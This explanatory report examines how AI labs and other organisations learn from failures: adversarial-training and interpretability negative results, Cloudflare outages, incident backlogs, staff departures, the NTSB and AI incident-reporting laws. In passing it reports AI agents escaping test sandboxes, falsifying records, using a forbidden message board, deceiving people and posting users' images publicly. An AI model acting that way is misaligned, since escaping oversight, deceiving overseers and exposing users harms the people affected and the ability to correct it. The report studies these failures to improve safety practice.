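- The group updated the model only once while collecting examples with its final tools. Contractors could keep reusing the same tricks, and the classifier may simply have learned to recognise them.
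- The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a story. A larger model would have made fewer such errors without teaching the group much about alignment.

Because these choices could explain the result, dmz did not present it as evidence that adversarial training fails. This was right because, as the arithmetic above shows, a project with known flaws is weak evidence about the idea behind it. The review also included an apology for the tone of Redwood's first announcement, which had given a misleading impression of success, and Redwood added a note to the original post.

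In the comments, Quintin Pope pointed out that GPT-3 correctly identified the injury in the exploding-eyes passage when he asked it to reason step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since the passage came from an attack on a different model. He argued that the important question was how hard it would be to find a failure by attacking GPT-3 in the same way, which Pope had not tried.

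Later work also found that this kind of reliability is hard to achieve, and suggests that one of the proposed fixes, updating a model more often, may not be enough. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues used repeated rounds of adversarial training on AI systems that play Go. The systems got better at resisting known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat them. Anthropic had more success in early 2025 with classifiers that block requests for dangerous knowledge. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got past the classifiers on every test question, but someone found one in a public trial soon afterwards. Better execution seems to help a lot, but it has not produced a system that never fails.

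Redwood itself never settled the question. dmz said that making all the changes would have meant starting again, and that the group could learn faster from simpler tasks. Redwood later moved on to other subjects.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes a model's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling up these autoencoders as one of its two main goals.

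In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why their team was giving work on autoencoders a lower priority. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder's features against, so the team tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised in ways that the detector had not seen in training.

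The team compared a detector based on a few autoencoder features with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in one layer of the model, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected the autoencoder detector to work better on unfamiliar disguises because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe scored about 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar examples, where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

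The autoencoders did help the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before making the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues thought the autoencoders might have learned the wrong features, or that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have performed best. They described their result as disheartening but not enough by itself to justify stepping back from the work. That decision also rested on negative results from other groups and a shortage of convincing successes. They still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the work if someone made progress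 on the main problems.

One of those other results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders on a range of detection tasks. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results". The autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on a stronger baseline. This supports DeepMind's finding, but the two studies are not fully independent because they share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda.

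Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provided more independent support in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested autoencoders on artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. DeepMind's enthusiasm for linear probes has also held up fairly well. In January 2026 its researchers described using probes to detect misuse of Gemini, although they first had to redesign the probes to handle much longer inputs.

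DeepMind continued to work on autoencoders, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of them for outside researchers. Anthropic also used autoencoder features that year to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. Smith and colleagues had expected autoencoders to remain useful for this kind of exploratory work.

### Workshops for negative results

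Academic researchers have tried to make reports like these normal. The ML Retrospectives workshops, which began at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, invited authors to write about flaws in their own earlier papers, such as overstated claims or experiments they would now do differently. The series ran again in 2020 but does not appear to have continued.

The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" accepts papers about good ideas that did not work as expected. It began at NeurIPS in 2020 and was still running in 2025. It has lasted longer than efforts to collect retrospectives, perhaps because researchers can submit a recent disappointment as a new publication, whereas writing a retrospective means criticising their own earlier paper, which may have helped them get a job. A similar workshop on negative results in language research also started in 2020.

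With the organisers' permission, the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by an AI system to the 2025 workshop, and reviewers gave one of them scores high enough for acceptance. That paper reported that a method for improving neural networks had failed to help. Sakana withdrew it as agreed. AI can make negative results easier to produce and write up, but readers still need to know whether the experiment was good enough for its failure to be informative.

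Failures are still hard to find, even with workshops. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that "surprisingly few" studies had reported sparse autoencoders failing to help with practical tasks, even though many groups were working on the method.

### Should a group publish its failures?

Companies sometimes have a strong commercial reason not to publish their failures. A detailed account of a failed training run can show rivals how a company builds its models and save them money. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some generative AI research for six months. The case for secrecy is much weaker for most alignment research, where the public benefits if rival companies avoid the same mistakes.

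Knowledge of failed runs often spreads by word of mouth. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel passes on what someone told him about why such runs go wrong. One possible cause is code that accidentally lets a model use later parts of a text while learning to predict earlier ones. Such accounts are useful, but readers cannot check a private conversation the way they can a logbook, and researchers without the right contacts may never hear about it.

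Individual researchers care more about their careers and time. A negative result is harder to publish at a leading conference, and the months spent making it rigorous could go into a project with a better chance of success. Smith and colleagues avoided some of this work by posting informal notes that they did not think suitable for a paper.

Writing up a failed project takes researchers' time but mostly benefits other people. If a write-up takes two weeks and repeating the project would take another group six months, publishing saves time overall as long as it has more than about an 8% chance of preventing one repeat (2 weeks ÷ 26 weeks). Funders and employers could give researchers more reason to write up failures by paying for the work and counting it when they decide on jobs and promotions.

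Leaving failures unpublished can also give other researchers a false picture of what works. Suppose 20 groups test an idea that does not work, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If exactly one does, and only positive results get published, readers will see that success and none of the 19 failures.

A careless report of failure could also do harm by putting people off an idea that deserved a better test. That is a reason to explain how hard the group tried, what else could account for the result and what would change its mind, as Redwood and DeepMind did. A short report with those details would usually be worth publishing, unless it revealed commercial secrets or information that could help someone cause harm.

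## Why do lessons go unused in fast-moving organisations?

An organisation can find the cause of a failure, publish it and still fail in much the same way soon afterwards. The system may change before the review is over, or incidents may happen faster than people can review them. New work may take priority over repairs, and the people who remember the lesson may leave. Cloudflare had two similar outages 17 days apart, and its own accounts show that it knew the lesson of the first before it was able to apply it.

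### Cloudflare's second outage

On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They raised the amount of each request that the company's firewall could hold for inspection, and released this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off, using a system that sends settings to the entire network within seconds. The new setting triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carried began to fail.

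The system that spread the setting was already under review because of the November outage. Cloudflare (2025) believed that the changes it had planned since then would have helped, but it had not finished deploying them. Seventeen days is very little time to change how machines in hundreds of cities receive their settings, so the delay was not necessarily due to neglect. Cloudflare could have introduced a temporary rule more quickly, telling engineers in November to use the instant route only in emergencies, although they might have counted a serious vulnerability as one. On 5 December it went further and locked down all changes to the network.

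One repair Prince promised in November was more global kill switches, which quickly turn off a faulty feature. The December change applied an existing kill switch to a type of rule nobody had tried it on before. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports kill switches but makes much the same point as Cook, that new defences bring new ways to fail.

Cloudflare then put its repair programme, Code Orange, ahead of all other work, with a deadline of the end of March 2026. On 20 February, a change made under that programme caused a third outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that engineers were automating the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle, a risky job previously done by hand. The new software was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting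 deletion, but it left one value blank, so the server returned every block and the software started deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer stopped it. Cloudflare restored the last of them five hours after the outage began.

Google's accidental disk erasure had a very similar cause. A program read an empty list as "everything". Google had published that lesson years earlier, but a company benefits from another's post-mortem only if someone turns the lesson into a check.

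### The system changes before the review ends

In late 2025 Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. The November fault produced error pages only in the new version, although it also made the old version give every visitor the same wrong score for how likely they were to be a bot. The December fault affected only the old version. Fixing only the code that crashed in November would not have helped the customers who lost service in December, but the lesson about releasing settings gradually applied to both versions.

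AI labs replace their systems even faster. When Anthropic revised its explanation of the Mythos 5 incidents in September 2026, it was already comparing the model with its successor. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found out why earlier models kept mentioning goblins. Outside testers may also have little time to check whether an old problem has returned. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release.

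A finding about one model's behaviour may be out of date by the time the review comes out. Findings about how the lab isolates its tests, who receives alerts and who can stop a run should last longer, because much of the equipment and many of the people will probably be the same for the next model. Investigators who are short of time should examine these arrangements first.

### Incidents arrive faster than people can review them

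If a lab records 60 incidents a week and its ten reviewers each finish four reviews a week, they complete 40 reviews and the backlog grows by 20 every week.

| Weeks since the backlog began | Incidents waiting | Wait for a new incident |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 2 weeks |
| 13 | 260 | 6.5 weeks |
| 26 | 520 | 13 weeks |
| 52 | 1,040 | 26 weeks |

After a year, reviewers would be starting on incidents from about four months earlier. A new incident would then wait six months for review, and by that time the model involved might no longer be in use.

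A lab with just enough reviewers to keep up would still have delays, because incidents come in clusters. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, incidents arrive at random and one team reviews them one at a time. The average wait before a review starts is *λ* ÷ (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)), where *λ* is the number of incidents that arrive each week and *μ* is the number the team can review. If a team can review ten incidents a week, the average wait is 0.4 weeks when eight arrive each week and 9.9 weeks when 9.9 arrive. A lab therefore needs some reviewers with time to spare, but they are easy to cut when little is going wrong.

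The real numbers may be much larger. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Microsoft's analysts needed more than four person-years to study 2,051 Azure incidents in detail. At that pace, 20,000 episodes would take about 40 person-years.

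Those episodes were not tens of thousands of accidents, however. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Labs run their models so often that a low rate still produces a high count. If a lab makes 500,000 test runs and a model misbehaves in 2% of them, there are 10,000 episodes to examine. Many of these would also share a cause, so a single review could cover hundreds. The figure comes from unnamed sources, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's review was slower than he wanted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him as saying that staff were working through "petabytes of agent activity logs". (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

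With this many episodes, the lab has to choose which ones to review in full, and it will sometimes choose badly. Anthropic missed one of the four serious incidents in its records when it first searched them.

### Repairs lose to new work

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) argues that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from goals such as innovation, but that this effect fades as other goals take over again, which leads to the next error. The theory was developed from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and the paper tests it on drug companies.

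UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes a study of 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. A serious error could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, refused approval by regulators or required to carry a new warning. After such an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles from new clinical trials. Over time this caution declined.

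The study is reasonable evidence for a cycle, but it measured attention indirectly. A company that has just lost a profitable drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and run more trials because regulators demand them. Once it has satisfied the regulators, it would run fewer trials even if nobody had forgotten anything.

In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro names complacency as the most common reason organisations forget lessons. After a long time without a serious error, managers resume cutting costs and launching products. Repairs left unfinished after the first few months then compete with projects whose benefits are much easier to see. Cloudflare avoided this by stopping other work soon after its second outage, and it completed Code Orange in the spring of 2026, shortly after its deadline.

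### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched Challenger in January 1986 despite a known problem with its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between each booster's sections. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but after several earlier flights engineers found that it had damaged some of them. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. On the very cold morning of the Challenger launch, the seal in one joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

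Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when people depart slightly from a standard, nothing terrible follows, and the departure becomes the new standard. They then judge the next departure against that new standard. Vaughan's account is disturbing because the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's procedures. The process could happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking the crew's lives.

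A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Challenger had its accident on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If a flaw had a 3% chance of destroying the shuttle each time, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. (The 3% is invented.)

AI labs are vulnerable to the same process because their tests produce a lot of alarming behaviour. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 tasks that were impossible to solve without escaping the test environment, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Staff who see such results every week may stop reacting to them. OpenAI's decision in June to let its hacking evaluation continue after an alert may be an example, though hindsight bias makes that easy to say now, since most strange results never lead to an accident.

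A lab can make this kind of drift easier to notice by writing down, before a test, what result would make it stop. Anyone who wants to relax the limit later should have to send a written explanation to someone outside the team.

### People who hold the lesson leave

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. He had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had already left, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

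Hiring can weaken an organisation's memory as quickly as resignations do. If 20% of staff leave each year and the company doubles in size each year, only 16% (0.8² ÷ 4) of the people working there two years after an incident will have been there when it happened. Robinson's seniority may therefore reflect rapid hiring as well as departures.

Reorganisation can have a similar effect. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that its staff would be "distributed among other teams". They still worked at OpenAI, but the company no longer had a group whose job was to study these questions.

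It is hard to show that a departure caused a particular failure. GitLab's data loss is suggestive, because the one colleague who understood the copying tool was unavailable on the night it seemed to hang. Cloudflare found that only a few people could use its emergency routes into its own systems. It set up backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 staff took part in a drill. Such drills help when people leave, because they pass on knowledge that a newcomer might never look up.

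### What former staff say about safety culture

Robinson explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He thought labs should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

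OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, on 28 September, after the model did badly on alignment tests and deceived people more. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI went further than the official reply in comments reproduced by Mowshowitz. He agreed that safety engineering from other fields had not taken enough hold in AI, and wrote that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

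Similar complaints go back at least two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were being "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to that article. Altman later explained why so many safety researchers had left, saying in a profile quoted by The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety.

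Anthropic has lost people too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team and resigned in February 2026. Sharma gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives". Neither company commented to NPR, but four days after Coxon's posts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same (NPR's report, republished in WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

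People who resign in protest are not representative of staff, and much of what they say is about culture in general, which is hard to check against particular post-mortems. Achiam's partial agreement strengthens Robinson's case, because Achiam had little to gain by criticising OpenAI. The claim that launches crowd out safety work also fits the pattern Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found in drug companies. Showing how often this happens would require a lab's own list of overdue action items, with the reasons for each delay.

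### Which remedies help?

With a short interim review, an organisation can apply a lesson while the full investigation continues. Cloudflare published its account of the December outage, including the faulty lines of code, the same day. An early explanation may be wrong, though. Anthropic published its first account of the Mythos 5 incidents within about a week and had to withdraw its main judgement in September. An interim review should therefore set out the timeline, the temporary restrictions and the unanswered questions, and leave judgements about the cause until later. It should also set a date for the full review, because a busy team may otherwise never do it.

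Tests and automatic rules can preserve a lesson after everyone who learned it has left. Cloudflare now keeps a set of engineering rules called the Codex. One bans a programming shortcut that let an oversized file cause a crash in November. An AI system flags proposed code that seems to break a rule, and a person must then review it. Cloudflare believes these rules would have stopped the faulty code behind both the November and December outages. That is plausible, but Cloudflare wrote the rules after seeing those faults, so stopping them would show little about how many new kinds of fault the system will catch.

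An AI lab can do the equivalent by adding a test for each failure to those that every new model must pass, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. These tests need regular revision, because a model can learn to pass a familiar test without losing the tendency that caused the failure.

The power to pause work is useful only if people use it quickly. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment again. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours later (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Fortune). In August OpenAI had announced a 30-minute limit on investigating severe alerts before a pause, but it is unclear whether this alert was severe enough for the limit to apply. The response was faster than in July but still slow for a system that can act in seconds. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models for the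 second time since July.

An automatic stop would be faster, but false alarms would interrupt useful work and might lead staff to weaken the trigger. The lab also needs a rule for restarting, because without one a pause only delays the next failure.

### Can AI clear the backlog?

AI can read far more post-mortems and transcripts than people can, so it is the most obvious way to shorten the queue. In 2024 researchers at Microsoft described RCACopilot, a system that gathers diagnostic data about a new incident, finds similar past incidents and uses a language model to choose the root-cause category. On a year of Microsoft incidents, it chose the right category about 77% of the time. But when the researchers gave rare and common categories equal weight, it scored only 0.53 out of 1, so it was much weaker on unusual causes, which engineers are least likely to recognise themselves. Newer models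 would probably do better.

The online fashion retailer Zalando spent two years using language models to look for patterns across its post-mortems, mainly in failures involving databases and other storage. Its engineers reported in 2025 that even a strong model attributed the failure to the wrong technology in about 10% of cases, typically when the post-mortem mentioned a product that had played no part in it. Zalando had people check the results.

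An error rate of 10% in a set of 20,000 episodes would mean about 2,000 wrong labels, which might not matter to a lab that only wants to know which problems are most common. Staff could estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points by checking 400 randomly chosen episodes by hand, since 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03. But a random sample would probably miss a single disastrous episode that the AI had labelled harmless, so people should read every episode that may have affected someone outside the lab.

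Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and his team had to leave most of the reading in the Hugging Face investigation to AI, and he half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". AI analysis also doesn't help with the later stages. If a lab can analyse ten times as many incidents but has no more engineers to make repairs, action items will pile up instead of unreviewed incidents.

### Does a fast organisation also correct its mistakes faster?

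Defenders of rapid release argue that it lets a company find and fix mistakes while they are small. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called iterative deployment "a massive success" and said that if AI is becoming too dangerous to scale up much further, people will have learned this because of iterative deployment.

Cloudflare's experience gives this argument some support. In December its engineers needed 24 minutes to find and undo a faulty setting, but the correction then reached the whole network in about a minute. A slower system would have protected customers from the mistake but might also have delayed the fix. Cloudflare has since tried to limit the damage from mistakes while keeping the speed. In one week in April 2026, it began more than 50 releases of the software that runs customers' programs. Each went first to a small group of non-paying customers, and monitors could reverse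 it automatically. If the December setting had first gone to 1% of the network, and engineers had taken as long to find the fault, it would have affected about 0.28% of traffic instead of 28%.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, regrets helping to popularise the term "iterative deployment". He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. But he objects to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up the release without teaching anyone much.

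Fast correction also requires someone to notice the failure quickly and be able to undo it. Cloudflare's monitors raised the alarm three minutes after the December outage began, and customers' websites worked again once engineers restored the old setting. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 ChatGPT users' images on public image-hosting sites. The company had worked to remove most of the images but could not notify the people affected. No later release can undo the exposure.

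## Who should investigate, and who should see the findings?

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of what its staff knew before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI chose what outside researchers could examine. A company can review its own failure, invite outsiders in or report to a regulator. In some industries, it must also answer to a public investigator with legal powers.

| Arrangement | Access | Expertise | Candour | Independence |
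|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Everything the company has kept | Knows the system best | Staff may speak freely, but managers decide what to publish | None |
| Invited outsiders | Whatever the company agrees to | High, though few people have it | Good if the company lets staff share confidential information | Partial, because the company may not invite them back |
| Regulator that receives reports | What the company sends | Varies | The company has reason to send the minimum | High, but the regulator relies on the company's account |
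| Public investigator | Can demand records and testimony | Often has to borrow it | Depends on how the law protects witnesses | Highest, if its members and budget are secure |

### How the NTSB works

The best-known public investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious accidents in other kinds of transport. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

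After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and records, and investigators can subpoena documents and testimony. The NTSB has only a few hundred staff, so it borrows expertise through its party system. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions send technical specialists to help gather facts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. These parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis, and its board members vote on the probable cause in public. A preliminary report usually appears within about a month, and the final one takes a year or two.

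The party system brings in people who may want to protect their employers, and a RAND study warned of this conflict of interest in 1999. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, because Tesla had published information that investigators had not yet checked. (Tesla said it had chosen to leave.)

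The NTSB can make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order a repair. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond to recommendations addressed to the department. By law, people suing for damages can use the facts that NTSB investigators collected but not the board's conclusions, which gives companies less reason to fight over the stated cause. The board can release transcripts of the relevant parts of cockpit voice recordings, but not the recordings themselves. It can disclose a trade secret when public safety requires it, after notifying the owner.

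### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

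The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people unless they concern accidents or crimes.

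A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. This protection is narrower than that of a fully blameless review because it does not cover deliberate rule-breaking.

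NASA has received about two million reports. They can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report it, but they can reveal a hazard before anyone dies.

AI labs have no equivalent. An engineer who saw agents using a forbidden message board could have reported it to such a body without knowing which manager to approach. Anonymity would be harder to protect, though. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States but only a handful of leading AI labs, so a report with enough detail to be useful might well identify the company, and perhaps the team.

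### The Cyber Safety Review Board

US cybersecurity had a weaker version of the NTSB for three years. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it started work within the Department of Homeland Security in February 2022. Its members came from government and private companies and kept their other jobs. The board had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate.

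The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, covered an intrusion from the previous year. Hackers linked to China had used a Microsoft signing key, made in 2016, to create passes to other people's email accounts. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department was the first to detect the intrusion, using detailed logs it had paid extra for. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

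The board also got Microsoft to correct its own post-mortem. In September 2023 Microsoft had written that the key probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It then found no evidence for this and told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report.

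This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a company's account even without legal powers, but Microsoft may have been unusually willing to cooperate because the US government is an important customer. The board also avoided the difficult subject of the SolarWinds espionage campaign. It never published a review of the campaign, although Biden's order had told it to begin there. Members' jobs also caused conflicts of interest. The deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and stepped aside for the Microsoft review.

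In January 2025 the new administration dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees, including this board, which had not finished investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The NTSB is much harder to shut down because it was established by an act of Congress, while this board existed only by presidential order.

### Why companies avoid written findings

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, so a frank post-mortem can help the people suing the company. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and a related rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a data breach, companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators.

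This does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its breach. Capital One already had a contract with the investigators before the breach, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court decided that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The ruling gave lawyers a reason to keep such findings from the people who could use them.

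Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, for their 2023 article on the effects of legal privilege, "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity". Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited their direct contact with the client. Some preferred investigators who did not already know the client's network. Lawyers also restricted who inside the company could see the findings, and often asked investigators not to write a report. Insurers, who might have compared breaches at many companies, could not get the information they needed.

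Interviews are a good way to discover such practices, but they can't show how common they are or how many later breaches they cause. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods want the law to protect breach investigations from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer directs them. In return, companies would have stronger duties to investigate attacks they suffer. The NTSB's rule on lawsuits is similar in spirit, since it protects the analysis but leaves the facts available.

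AI labs have so far published more than these findings would suggest. But OpenAI has said very little about why its staff let the tests continue, and a written admission about this would be especially useful to someone suing the company. OpenAI has not given legal risk as its reason for saying so little, and there could be other reasons.

### What the law requires after an AI incident

California was the first US state to require reports of serious incidents from developers of the most powerful models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, there are four kinds of "critical safety incident":

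- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

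California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the attack killed and injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reported that OpenAI had no duty to report it, but partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes evaluations only from its deception category, and only when the developer designed them to draw out deception, whereas ExploitGym tests hacking. The attack arguably fits the deception category because the agents falsified records, but OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the falsified records showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

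New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reports much sooner than California does and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The list of what a report must contain, which IRMI reproduces, is almost identical to California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not.

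| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, with some definitions matched to California's | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
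| Required contents | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Includes the chain of events, the harm, the response and a root cause analysis |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The new state office | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Only the European code requires developers to analyse causes. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. This rule probably covered the Hugging Face attack, because one of the models involved was already a public product.

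OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If all three deadlines had applied, New York would have received a report by 23 July, the AI Office by 25 July and California by 4 August. A first report on any of these dates could have contained little reliable information about causes. The European code deals with this by requiring regular updates and a final report within 60 days of the incident ending. California allows developers to amend their reports when they learn more but does not require it.

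Most of this information will stay private. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, though officials may share them with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The public will get anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Because the rules cover so few companies, officials may have to choose between publishing figures too vague to be very useful and including details that identify a company.

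### Calls for a public investigator

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents. They argued, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to examine an event like the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined OpenAI's conduct had done so with its permission.

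The new body would be modelled on the NTSB. It could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could open an investigation only when an incident met a defined trigger, and it would have to keep to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

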